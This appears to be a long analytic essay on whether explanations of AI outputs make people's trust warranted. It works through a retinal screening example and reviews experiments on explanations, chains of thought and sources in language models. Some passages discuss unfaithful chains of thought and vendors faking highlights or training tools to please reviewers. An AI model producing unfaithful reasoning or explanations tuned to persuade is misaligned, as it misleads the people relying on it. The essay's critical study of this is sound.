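The error rates of a guarantee determine how far the ophthalmologist's odds should move, but her actual odds may move more or less than that. She might ignore a strong guarantee because she doesn't understand it, or be impressed by highlights that any tool could produce. Researchers can find out how people's trust actually changes only by testing them.

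### The two-by-two test

Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and researchers can test this like any other causal claim. They measure how much people trust a system, then change how well it keeps its contract, for example by damaging it, improving it, or swapping it for one that always gives the right answer. They then measure people's trust again, and if it hasn't changed, it was unwarranted.

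This test can't show what an explanation added, because people may have noticed the change from the system's outputs alone. To isolate the explanation's effect, researchers need four groups, one for each combination of system (sound or unsound) and explanation (given or withheld). They assign people to the groups at random and don't tell them which system they have. For the screening tool, the sound system could be a network trained to respond to lesions, and the unsound one a network trained to respond to the camera's ring.

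Suppose that without explanations, 60% of doctors rely on the sound system and 50% on the unsound one. Here is what might happen with two explanation methods, A and B.

| | Rely on the sound system | Rely on the unsound system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Method A | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Method B | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

With Method A, another 20 doctors in every 100 rely on each system. But the gap in reliance between the two systems is still 10 points, so on average the doctors are no better at telling them apart. Method B raises reliance on the sound system just as much and reduces reliance on the unsound one. If the researchers had tested only the sound system, the two methods would have looked equally good.

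With the clinic's stakes, method A is worse than no explanations. Of every 100 tools, 80 are good, meaning they meet the contract, and 20 are bad. A doctor gains 1 unit by relying on a good tool and loses 9 by relying on a bad one. Without explanations, doctors would rely on 48 good tools and 10 bad ones, for a net loss of 42 units. With method A, they would rely on 64 good tools and 14 bad ones and lose 62 units. With method B, they would rely on 64 good tools and 6 bad ones and gain 10 units.

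Researchers can also measure the gap in odds instead of percentage points. Without explanations, the odds that a doctor relies on the sound system are 1.5 times the odds for the unsound one. With method A, the ratio is 1.7. Researchers who use logistic regression, which works with odds, could therefore report that method A slightly improved discrimination. They should choose the scale before they collect the data. The gains and losses are probably the best scale if they are known, as in this example.

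The test also needs many people. If each person makes one decision, researchers need a little over 40 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting method B's 40-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 10-point improvement takes about 700 people in each group, or 2,800 in all. No clinic has that many ophthalmologists, so a vendor or a regulator would have to run the test, perhaps by having each doctor judge many systems.

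### The explainability–trust hypothesis

Many researchers have asked only whether explanations increase trust. The assumption behind this, which Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) call the explainability–trust hypothesis in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, is that explainability is a suitable means of facilitating trust. They list dozens of papers that connect the two, then show that experiments up to 2021 gave the hypothesis only mixed support. Some explanations increased trust, but Kizilcec and colleagues found that too much information eroded it, and Papenmeier and colleagues found that explanations either had no effect or reduced it. In another experiment, explaining an automated scheduling decision did not change healthcare workers' judgments of how just it was.

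Kästner and colleagues suggest three reasons why an explanation might fail to increase trust:

- the person already trusts the system completely;
- the explanation reveals a problem with the system;
- the person can't understand the explanation or use it to evaluate the system.

Testing the hypothesis as it stands would count all three cases as failures, but only an explanation that people can't understand or use has clearly failed. An explanation that reveals a real problem has worked. If trust is already complete, an explanation can't raise it, though it could still lower trust in an unsound system. The two-by-two test separates these cases because it includes a system that people ought to distrust.

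Kästner and colleagues conclude that engineers should generally prioritize trustworthiness over trust, and that explanations can contribute to trustworthiness. The second conclusion relies on their definition of a trustworthy system, which depends partly on whether a given person would be justified in believing that the system works. In the terms used here, they claim that explanations can help justify trust. This is plausible, but it does not show that people's trust will change in response.

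Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) make a related criticism in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*. People can fail to rely on a system when they should, or rely on it when they shouldn't. Raising trust reduces the first kind of mistake, but to avoid the second, people must be able to identify reasons not to rely on the system. Lowering everyone's trust would prevent some mistakes of the second kind, but it would also stop people from relying on good systems.

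Visser and colleagues suggest that researchers measure distrust separately from trust. Some psychologists think the two are different dimensions, so a doctor can have high hopes for a tool and still watch it warily. A single scale from "no trust" to "complete trust" can't represent this combination, and she might get the same middling score as a colleague with no opinion. Little work has tested whether the two dimensions are really separate, but the possibility is a reason to ask additional questions about distrust.

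Atf and Lewis provide the broadest estimate of how explainability relates to reported trust. They searched for papers published between 2017 and 2024 and selected 90 studies from 1,305. Their pooled correlation is 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218. They call this moderate in the abstract, but it is weak by the scale they use in the paper. On average, explainability would account for about 4% of the variation in trust. Results also differed considerably between studies, and Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance.

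This is reasonable evidence that people say they trust explainable systems slightly more, but not that the extra trust is warranted. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust mainly with questionnaires. The other 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, which makes it harder to know what the pooled number measures.

People can also trust a system for reasons unrelated to its explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that showed them their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated detailed explanations of the tool's data and calculations, but the explanations hardly affected whether they intended to use it. They trusted it largely because they believed it was made by researchers rather than a company.

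### Whether decisions improve

If explanations help people tell good advice from bad, their decisions should improve. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for such improvements in 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. An effect size is the difference in performance between two conditions, divided by how much performance varies, and one experiment can supply several.

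People with AI performed better than people alone, by 0.64 on this scale, but worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the person and the AI was better alone. Explanations did not significantly change either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and study other factors, such as how people and AI divide a task.

A non-significant result does not show that explanations have no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues compared effect sizes from different experiments, which also used different tasks, people and AI systems. They pooled all kinds of explanation, so the effects of good and bad ones could have cancelled out. They also say they had too few studies to tell whether explanations work better with some types of AI than with others.

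Their best clue about discrimination comes from an experiment that used the same design for three tasks. When people looked for fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. When they identified birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, an ophthalmologist may use the tool well without highlights, while a nurse who can't recognise a lesion may use it badly even with them.

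Later work seems more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for experiments with generative AI, extract the results and pool them. By 26 October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier analysis. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (0.35). This time, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

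This comparison is not good evidence that explanations improve discrimination. It is exploratory, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. They also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Experiments with explanations may also have differed from those without in ways that affected performance.

A more basic problem is that people can perform better without learning when to trust the AI. Suppose an ophthalmologist classifies 70 of 100 photographs correctly on her own, and the tool classifies 90 correctly. An explanation that persuades her to accept every result would raise her score to 90, even though she would no longer catch any of the tool's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues find that people gained more from AI when the AI was better than they were. Comparing people using AI with whichever does better alone, the person or the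 AI, would be more informative, because deferring to the tool could at best match that score. But their paper reports an association with explanations only for the gain over people alone.

### Right and wrong answers from language models

Some experiments with language models come close to the two-by-two design, but they vary whether each answer is right rather than whether the whole system is sound. They therefore test whether an explanation helps someone judge a particular case. Buijsman thought a good track record could not help with this.

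*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) asked 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them answers from an imaginary AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half came with explanations, and half came with links to sources, in every combination. Participants agreed with Theta at the following rates.

| What Theta provided | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Gap |
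|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The gap is negative in the first row because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations alone raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, much like method A. The rise was larger for right answers, but the researchers report no significant difference between the two. When Theta also gave sources, explanations raised agreement slightly more for wrong answers than for right ones.

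The researchers do report a significant result for accuracy, which explanations increased when Theta was right and reduced when it was wrong. This result doesn't show whether explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. With only two possible answers, anyone who agrees with a wrong answer is wrong, so an explanation that increases agreement whether Theta is right or wrong will always produce this pattern.

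Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of explanation on high-school graduates, who could follow an argument but probably couldn't check the answer. Each participant saw eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

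| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, every kind of explanation widened the gap between people's acceptance of right and wrong answers, and the full chain of thought widened it as much as the two-sided arguments did. The full chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for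 and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation.

The experiment is too small to settle the matter. Each group had 25 people, who each judged four right and four wrong answers, so each percentage rests on about 100 judgements. The standard error of the difference between two gaps is then about 10 points, even if we ignore that judgements by the same person are related, so an apparent improvement of 15 points could easily be due to chance. The two-sided arguments look promising, since they were the only explanations that noticeably reduced acceptance of wrong answers, and somebody should test them on more people.

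### When people know something that the AI doesn't

A larger experiment kept the AI the same and changed how good the alternative, people's own judgment, was. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to decide which job candidates to hire. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI both had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also had a rating for how well each candidate's personality fitted the job. The researchers told them that the AI lacked this rating, which mattered more than either of the others.

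Chen and colleagues designed the task so that the AI was more accurate than people without the extra rating and less accurate than people with it. Participants should therefore have relied on the AI much less in the second half. They made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, then made a final decision. Some saw a short or long version of the AI's reasoning, while others saw only a message that the AI was thinking.

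| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI, first half | Agreed with the AI, second half | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 88.7% | 77.3% | 11.5 points |
| Brief reasoning | 90.0% | 81.3% | 8.7 points |
| Extensive reasoning | 90.7% | 81.7% | 9.0 points |

Seeing the reasoning raised agreement by 1 or 2 points when the AI was the better judge and by about 4 points when it was the worse one. Part of this difference may arise because agreement was already near 90% when the AI was the better judge, which left little room for it to rise. But the extra rating did help people less when they saw reasoning. It improved accuracy by 18.2 points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 for those who saw brief reasoning and 15.0 for those who saw extensive reasoning.

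The effects are small, and the participants were not professional recruiters. The result still matters for the clinic, because an ophthalmologist often knows things the photograph does not show, such as a patient's symptoms. A persuasive account of how the tool read the photograph, even if true, could lead her to give that knowledge too little weight. Telling her what the tool leaves out, as Chen and colleagues told their participants, would not be enough to prevent this.

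### Misleading and empty explanations

In the experiment with Theta, every explanation of a wrong answer was misleading, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct and used what it wrote. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each response justified its answer. When there were no sources, the average rating was 5.52 for explanations of right answers and 5.51 for explanations of wrong ones. The ratings were high but contained almost no information about whether the answers were right.

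People did notice some faults. Three of the 12 misleading explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that over two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. The finding is also not very reassuring, because a better language model would presumably contradict itself less often when it is wrong.

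Explanations can also mislead people about the system itself. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, but for only 56.5% of the full chains of thought. Yet a different model had written the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, so they did not record how R1 reached its answers. A chain of thought may also be unfaithful, but it at least comes from the model that gave the answer. Palod and colleagues also cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that when people saw each explanation on its own, they rated unfaithful ones as no less trustworthy than genuine ones.

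An empty explanation is a useful control, like a placebo in a drug trial. It should match a real explanation in length and apparent confidence but be equally likely to accompany a sound or an unsound system. If it increases reliance as much as the real explanation does, the real one's content had no additional effect.

The nearest example is an experiment on hotel reviews that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Heatmaps over random words helped participants almost as much as real ones. If researchers had compared the real heatmaps only with no heatmaps, they would have attributed the whole gain to the explanation method.

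For the clinic, researchers could add a third row to the two-by-two design, with fake highlights that software places on the lesion whatever the network is doing. Suppose that reliance on the sound system is 60% without highlights, 78% with fake ones and 80% with real ones. The real highlights then increase reliance by only 2 points more than the fake ones do. The fake highlights would probably also increase reliance on the unsound system, so the real ones could still be worth having if they reduced it.

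### Making answers easier to check

In the Theta experiment, links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which the explanations had failed to do. Links alone raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and reduced agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%, a statistically significant difference. Theta's explanation could support either answer, but the sources were real and mostly accurate, so people who read them could find out the answer without having to judge Theta's argument.

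Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37.0% of the time and those who didn't were right 24.2% of the time. Participants spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they clicked and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. The difference in accuracy may exaggerate the benefit of clicking, because participants chose whether to click and more careful people may have clicked more often.

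The mere presence of links also affected people. Some participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers that had no links. A dishonest vendor could exploit this. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinise language models in real conversations, cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer.

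Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, such "cognitive forcing" may reduce over-reliance, but it takes effort, and the value of explanations depends on how much effort they require. In Chen and colleagues' study, participants had to decide for themselves first, and the AI's reasoning still affected them too much.

Reducing over-reliance can be as undiscriminating as increasing trust. Palod and colleagues report that Bo and colleagues tested several ways to discourage over-reliance on language models, and found that these reduced it without making reliance more appropriate. If a warning reduced reliance on the unsound system from 50% to 30% and on the sound one from 60% to 40%, the gap between them would still be 10 points. At the clinic's stakes, doctors would then rely on 32 good tools and 6 bad ones and lose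 22 units instead of 42, but they would do better still by ignoring all the tools.

This suggests that the vendor should make the tool's results easier to check before trying to increase their acceptance. It could show the ophthalmologist how the tool's results on photographs from her own camera compared with the diagnoses that doctors later confirmed. Reviewing these would take her longer than glancing at highlights, but it would give her evidence that does not depend on whether she finds the vendor's account of the tool convincing.

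### What to measure

Many studies rely on questionnaires because they are quick and cheap. But questionnaires can mislead, because people can rate good and bad evidence the same, as the ratings of Theta's explanations show. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which examines how errors and tone in a model's reasoning affect its users, also notes that the trust people report may differ from how much they rely on a system.

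Researchers can observe reliance directly, but agreement with the AI is a poor measure of it if people would have given the same answer anyway. Chen and colleagues' participants agreed with the AI on 77% of the candidates. Many of them had presumably reached the same decision before they saw its recommendation. Counting how often people switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it would show its influence more clearly.

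Reliance also depends on how much people trust themselves. Visser and colleagues describe a 1994 study in which operators did not use an automated system if they trusted it less than their own ability. The extra rating that Chen and colleagues gave their participants could have reduced agreement by making them more confident in themselves, without changing what they thought of the AI. Records of real conversations have a similar limitation, because they show what users typed next but usually not what they believed or went on to do.

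Some researchers instead ask people to predict what a system will do with a new case, which tests whether an explanation has helped them understand the system. An ophthalmologist who correctly predicts that a tool will miss small lesions understands it well, but she should not trust it.

### Put something at stake

Trust requires risk, and most experiments involve very little. Everyone who answered questions with Theta's help received $3.75 whether they were right or wrong, so they lost no money by agreeing with a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues paid 7.5 cents for each correct decision, and Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgement about the AI's answers. These payments give people a reason to concentrate, but they do not reproduce the risk in the clinic's decision.

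A participant who thinks an answer has probability p of being right can expect to earn 25p cents by accepting it and 25(1 − p) cents by rejecting it, so she should accept it whenever p is above 0.5. The ophthalmologist's threshold was 0.9, so someone who puts the probability at 0.7 should accept the answer in the experiment but refuse to rely on the tool at the clinic. We therefore can't infer from a high acceptance rate in the experiment that doctors would over-rely on the tool, or from a low rate of mistakes that they would be careful enough.

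Researchers could match the clinic's threshold by changing the payments. They could give each participant some money at the start, then add $1 if she relies on a sound system, take away $9 if she relies on an unsound one, and change nothing if she does not rely on it. She would then expect to gain from relying on the system only if she thought the probability that it was sound was above 0.9. Even with the same threshold, people may treat a few dollars differently from a patient's sight.

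### Compare people's beliefs with the calculation

Even with the right payments, whether someone relies on a system shows only which side of the threshold they are on. To test whether trust changes by the specified amount, researchers have to ask people how likely they think it is that the system is sound, both before and after they see the evidence. Researchers also need to know the evidence's likelihood ratio, which they can measure if they build the sound and unsound systems themselves.

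Suppose, as before, that highlights fall on the lesion for 90% of photographs with the sound system and 30% with the unsound one. An ophthalmologist who starts with a probability of 0.8 that the system is sound should raise it to about 0.92 after seeing one photograph with highlights on the lesion. If the highlights fall elsewhere, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.7, or 1/7, and she should lower it to about 0.36.

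A doctor who raises her probability from 0.8 to 0.99 when the highlights fall on the lesion has overreacted, although she relies on the tool just as she would have at 0.92. The mistake would matter if it led her to stop checking the tool's results, which requires a probability of at least about 0.983. A doctor who stays at 0.8 has learned nothing from the highlights, perhaps because she didn't understand them or because she suspects that the vendor faked them. Researchers would have to ask her which, since a clearer explanation might help if she didn't understand the highlights but probably not if she suspects they were faked.

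People are often bad at putting numbers on their beliefs, so researchers should also check those numbers against how the tools behave. If doctors give each of a group of tools a probability of about 0.9 of keeping the contract, roughly nine in ten of those tools should keep it. If only seven in ten do, the explanations have left the doctors overconfident, even if the doctors say the explanations were helpful.

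## Obstacles to a theory that covers every trustor and system

The clinic's calculations depend on one doctor's prior, her stakes and her knowledge of how often bad tools look good. A general theory would have to work for people who differ in all three, which is the first of four obstacles. The others are that whoever checks a system must also be checked, that explanations take time to find, and that disclosing something can change it.

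### Who the explanation is for

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 triples everybody's odds, but it changes the decision only for people it moves from below their threshold to above it. If the threshold is 0.9, their priors lie between 0.75 and 0.9. Someone at 0.7 remains unconvinced, and someone at 0.95 would have used the tool anyway. A ratio of 19 widens the range to between 0.32 and 0.9, but no finite ratio covers every prior. So an explanation could not change everyone's decision, even if everyone understood it perfectly.

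The ratio also varies with what people know. It is close to 1 for a layperson who cannot tell a lesion from dust on the lens, and it can fall below 1 for a suspicious expert. Suppose a doctor has heard that some vendors fake their highlights, and thinks that 50% of good tools and 80% of bad ones would produce perfect highlights on 20 photographs in a row. Perfect highlights should lower her probability that the tool is good from 0.8 to 0.71. A colleague who has never heard of faking would reasonably raise her own probability after seeing the same highlights.

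Experiments have found that users' knowledge affects trust in different ways. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) studied 139 people who used AI to help block malicious internet domains. Explanations did not increase trust, and users who knew the field reported lower trust after seeing them. These users seem to have applied their own criteria, and seeing where the AI drew the line may have made its decisions look more ambiguous. Their lower trust does not seem to have helped them, since their performance did not improve. In *Social Explainability of AI*, by contrast, more technical information predicted higher trust among people with higher digital literacy. The two results are compatible, because someone can be comfortable with computers without knowing how to spot a malicious domain. But they suggest that "expert" is too coarse a category for a theory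 to use.

The best reply is to state which trustors the theory covers. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) defines explainability as a process that produces understanding in "a selected group of explainees", who interpret what they see using their background knowledge. A claim about trust can also be limited to a selected group. For example, it might cover all ophthalmologists who can tell a lesion from a camera's ring and have a prior of at least 0.7 and a threshold of at most 0.9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio above about 3.9 is enough for all of them. If the group also includes people with a threshold of 0.98, the ratio has to be above 21.

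Researchers must be able to identify the group before anyone sees the explanation. A theory about "people whom these highlights convince" predicts nothing, because the highlights convince every member by definition. Job titles are easy to check, but two ophthalmologists can have very different suspicions about vendors, so researchers would have to survey a sample of ophthalmologists. The members must also want the same thing explained. Ordish, Brigden and Hall (2020), in *Black box medicine and transparency*, point out that people in healthcare want explanations of different phenomena for different reasons. With these restrictions, differences between trustors limit the scope of a general theory but do not rule one out.

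### Where the checking can stop

An explanation or an audit is evidence only to someone who has some trust in whoever supplies it. *Explanation and Trust* (Pieters, 2010) describes a tree of questions that a user might ask an expert system. The user asks why the system made a decision, then how it got there, then why it took those steps. The system can then only reply "Ask the designer!", and the designer says that the approach came from a research paper. The user could then ask why she should believe the paper.

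This regress is harmless to understanding. Ordish and colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Lipton, who observed that an explanation can help us understand something even if we cannot explain the explanation. The regress is more serious for trust, because if the designer is lying, the earlier answers may be worthless too.

But the trustor doesn't need certainty, so she can stop checking once the remaining doubt is small enough for her purposes. If there is a probability f that the last checker would approve anything, the likelihood ratio of an approval cannot exceed 1/f. The ophthalmologist needed a ratio of 2.25, so if the check is otherwise perfect, she can rely on a checker that she thinks has up to about a 44% chance of being worthless. She can accept this much doubt largely because her prior is already 0.8. A patient who needs a ratio of 12.25 can accept only about 8%. Either of them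 may be unsure about f, but in this simple case she can use her average estimate of it and doesn't need a further level of checking.

The trustor then has to choose where to stop. The most direct option is to verify the tool herself. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* uses "litmus test" for a successful outcome that outsiders can recognise, such as a bridge that stays up. But outsiders often choose bad litmus tests. The watchdog Charity Navigator long judged charities mainly by how little they spent on overheads, and charities responded by employing too few people to do their work well. The clinic can use a better test by comparing the tool's results with diagnoses that doctors later confirmed. It still has to trust those doctors, but not the vendor. A patient can't run this test because she receives only one result.

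Someone who cannot verify a claim can look for independent checkers. Nguyen describes a method that the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls indirect calibration. We can see that bridges stay up, so we trust engineers, who trust materials scientists, who trust certain physicists. Neighbouring fields overlap enough for each to judge the next. But errors accumulate along such a chain. If each of four judgements has an independent 95% chance of being right, all four are right only 81% of the time. Having several checkers examine the same tool separately reduces the chance of error, unless they all rely on the same thing, such as test photographs from the vendor.

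Institutions help people who can judge neither an AI system nor those who check it. Duenser and Douglas call this procedural trust and say it can develop when both sides accept a set of procedures as legitimate. Nguyen objects that expert regulators decide out of public view and may come to serve the industry they regulate, so relying on them only moves the question of trust "up a level". That is true, but the question can be easier to answer for a regulator than for a new tool. A new tool has no record, whereas a regulator may have approved hundreds of tools, and outsiders can count how many failed.

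The regress rules out a theory in which explanations completely replace trust. A theory can accommodate the regress by requiring the trustor to state where she stops it and how likely she is to accept a bad system by stopping there.

### Explanation as a search

The explainer and the trustor may also fail to find an explanation in time, even when one exists that would satisfy the trustor. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that this can happen even if both are honest and rational, want the explanation to succeed, communicate perfectly and have some knowledge in common.

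They represent each person's knowledge as a network of concepts, with links between concepts that fit together. To explain a new concept, the explainer has to find a concept the listener already has and show how it leads to the new one. In one of their examples, a biologist explains protein folding to a computer scientist, who may know nothing about amino acids but understands optimisation. Neither can see the other's network, so the biologist has to discover that optimisation is a good place to start.

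The model works as follows:

1. The explainer has N concepts, including the one to be explained. The listener shares K of the others.
2. The explainer tries one concept at a time. Each try has a cost.
3. If the listener shares the concept, the explanation succeeds and produces a benefit B. If not, the explainer can try another.
4. Every concept in the explainer's network links to every other, so any shared concept will do.
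5. Neither person knows K. Each failure is evidence that they share less than they thought.
6. They stop when the chance that the next try succeeds, multiplied by B, is less than its cost.

An explainer with N concepts, K of which the listener shares, needs N/(K + 1) tries on average to succeed. With 300 concepts, that is about 27 tries if the listener shares 10 of them and 150 if the listener shares only one.

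Now suppose they initially consider every amount of overlap equally likely. The first try has a 1/2 chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 1/3 chance, and try t has a 1/(t + 1) chance if all earlier tries have failed. (Truong and colleagues' formula for the second try contains an algebraic slip, but their conclusion that the chance falls is correct.) If each try reduces their net benefit by a tenth of B, they should stop after eight failures, because the ninth try has a 1/10 chance of success and would gain nothing on average. But if they actually share 10 of the explainer's other 299 concepts, there is a 76% chance that the first eight tries all fail. They would then be right to give up, given what they know, even though an explanation was available.

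People who are confident about how much they share should keep trying for longer, because a few failures hardly change their estimate. Truong and colleagues simulated a network of 300 concepts with an expected overlap of 10. When the explainer was confident in that estimate, the expected benefit of another try rose at first, because each failure ruled out a useless starting point, and then fell. When the explainer was less confident, the expected benefit fell from the start.

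### What the search model assumes

The fully linked network in Truong and colleagues' model is the best case for explanation only if the explainer searches blindly. They consider it the best case because real networks have gaps that make searching harder, but their model does not let the listener begin by saying, for example, that she is an eye doctor. If that remark reduced the candidates to 20 concepts, 10 of which she shared, the explainer would need about two tries on average instead of 27.

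They also conclude that explainers who know more may have less reason to start explaining. This assumes that the overlap stays fixed as the explainer's knowledge grows. If the explainer's network grows from 300 concepts to 600 and the overlap stays at 10, the average number of tries doubles to about 55. If the overlap grows to 20, the average is about 29. A language model trained on a large share of what people have written probably shares more concepts with a given user than most specialists do, so its breadth could make explanation easier.

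The stopping rule depends only on the next try, which can be a mistake when the chance of success is rising. Suppose two people know that they share exactly one of three concepts, and each try costs 0.4B. The first try has a 1/3 chance of success, so under the rule they would not start. But if they keep trying until they succeed, they need two tries on average, at a cost of 0.8B, which leaves an average net gain of 0.2B.

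These objections weaken some of the paper's conclusions but not the main one, which is that people with limited time and no knowledge of how much they share will sometimes miss an explanation that exists. A person who gets no explanation can still refuse to use the system, so trust is not inevitable. Truong and colleagues acknowledge this choice, but their model cannot determine which option is right because it has no variable for the system's reliability.

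The model also assumes that the listener accepts any path the explainer finds, however long. A listener who accepts twelve steps she cannot check is already trusting the explainer at each step. The model therefore involves trust both when explanation succeeds and when it fails.

If trust sometimes has to come before explanation, it needs other evidence. Truong and colleagues suggest verified track records in particular domains, like the record of correct answers that leads people to trust calculators. They warn that people might instead come to trust a language model because of its facile explanations, and then demand fewer explanations. They also think trust is an inferior substitute for understanding, because people who accept something without understanding it cannot easily adapt it. A doctor who uses the screening tool only because of its record may have little idea what to expect when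 the clinic changes its camera.

A general theory therefore cannot guarantee every trustor an explanation, and it has to account for the time and effort of finding one. In the earlier calculation, the highlights were worth 0.18 units to the ophthalmologist. If learning to interpret them would take time worth 0.3 units, she should use that time for something else, such as testing the tool.

### Whether transparency drives out trust

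Duenser and Douglas report an argument that people who ask for more transparency are asking for more control, which reduces the risk they face and so their need to trust. For example, someone who checks every result herself doesn't need to trust the tool. This argument conflicts with what has seemed true so far, that more information is better as long as it is accurate and practical to obtain.

This conflict is serious only if trust means not monitoring or not questioning. If trust means a sufficiently high probability that the tool will keep its contract, checking can increase that probability, and some risk remains unless the tool is certain to keep it. This part of the conflict therefore limits which definitions of trust a theory can use, but it does not make a theory impossible.

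A more troublesome possibility is that disclosure changes what people disclose. Nguyen quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures that people who know their words will become public "may massage the truth". Nguyen thinks the damage can go further and affect what experts do as well as what they say. Experts often have good reasons that outsiders cannot assess, so if they have to justify themselves to outsiders, they may do one of the following:

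- invent a justification and act as before, which Nguyen calls deception;
- avoid actions that they cannot justify publicly, which he calls limitation;
- start to pursue whatever the public can measure, which he calls guidance.

His examples include the National Endowment for the Arts, a US agency that members of Congress accused of mishandling money because plays it had funded sold few tickets. Ticket sales were public, so the agency could not falsify the figures. It could have picked the best plays from those likely to sell reasonably well, or it could have started choosing plays for their sales. Another example is the US State Department, which rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, and so would look worse.

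Nguyen is writing about people who know that others are watching them, which describes the developers of a retinal screening network but not the network itself. A vendor that wants to please clinics could fake the highlights, restrict the tool to signs that ophthalmologists already recognise, or train it to produce highlights that doctors like. Even an honest restriction might make the tool less accurate. If an unrestricted tool would find 97 of every 100 diseased eyes and a restricted one 95, requiring recognisable reasons would mean missing two more diseased eyes in every 100. OpenAI's researchers called a similar loss a "legibility tax". The loss may be acceptable if the explanations help clinics reject bad tools.

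Nguyen does not oppose transparency in general. He thinks it is especially justified for COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, because its developers had to choose between conceptions of fairness but are not experts on fairness. He also thinks that disclosure to fellow experts does less damage than disclosure to the public. An ophthalmologist is therefore a better audience than a newspaper for an explanation of a screening tool's output, although she too could reject a useful sign because it is new to her.

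A general theory cannot assume that error rates measured before vendors knew what clinics look for will still hold afterwards. Researchers would have to measure them again, or use a check that limits what even a dishonest vendor can achieve.

### Explanation for trust and for confidence

Honest disclosure can also reduce reliance on a good system by making people think about it. Pieters follows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann in distinguishing confidence from trust. People have confidence in a system if they rely on it without considering the risks or the alternatives, and they trust it if they have compared them and decided to rely on it. For example, most people have confidence in their electricity supply but trust the bank they chose for their savings.

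Pieters argues that trust and confidence call for different explanations. An explanation for trust opens the black box and describes how the system works, so that people can compare it with the alternatives. An explanation for confidence leaves the box closed and gives reasons for accepting the results. If it is too detailed, it can make people uneasy by drawing their attention to risks they had not considered. An explanation for trust can also be too detailed, because people can't base a decision on information they can't process.

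Pieters's main example is electronic voting. In British trials, voters could choose between several ways of voting, so they needed explanations for trust. Dutch local authorities chose for their voters, and the government mostly offered reassurance that the machines worked. A pressure group then challenged the machines' security, people began to compare them with paper voting, and the Netherlands abandoned electronic voting. Pieters considers the government's approach sensible because citizens had no choice of method. But citizens who cannot choose a voting machine can still campaign against it, as the Dutch pressure group did, and they lose as much from a miscount as voters who can choose. Reassurance gives them no reason to rely on a machine if the government could offer the same reassurance about an insecure one.

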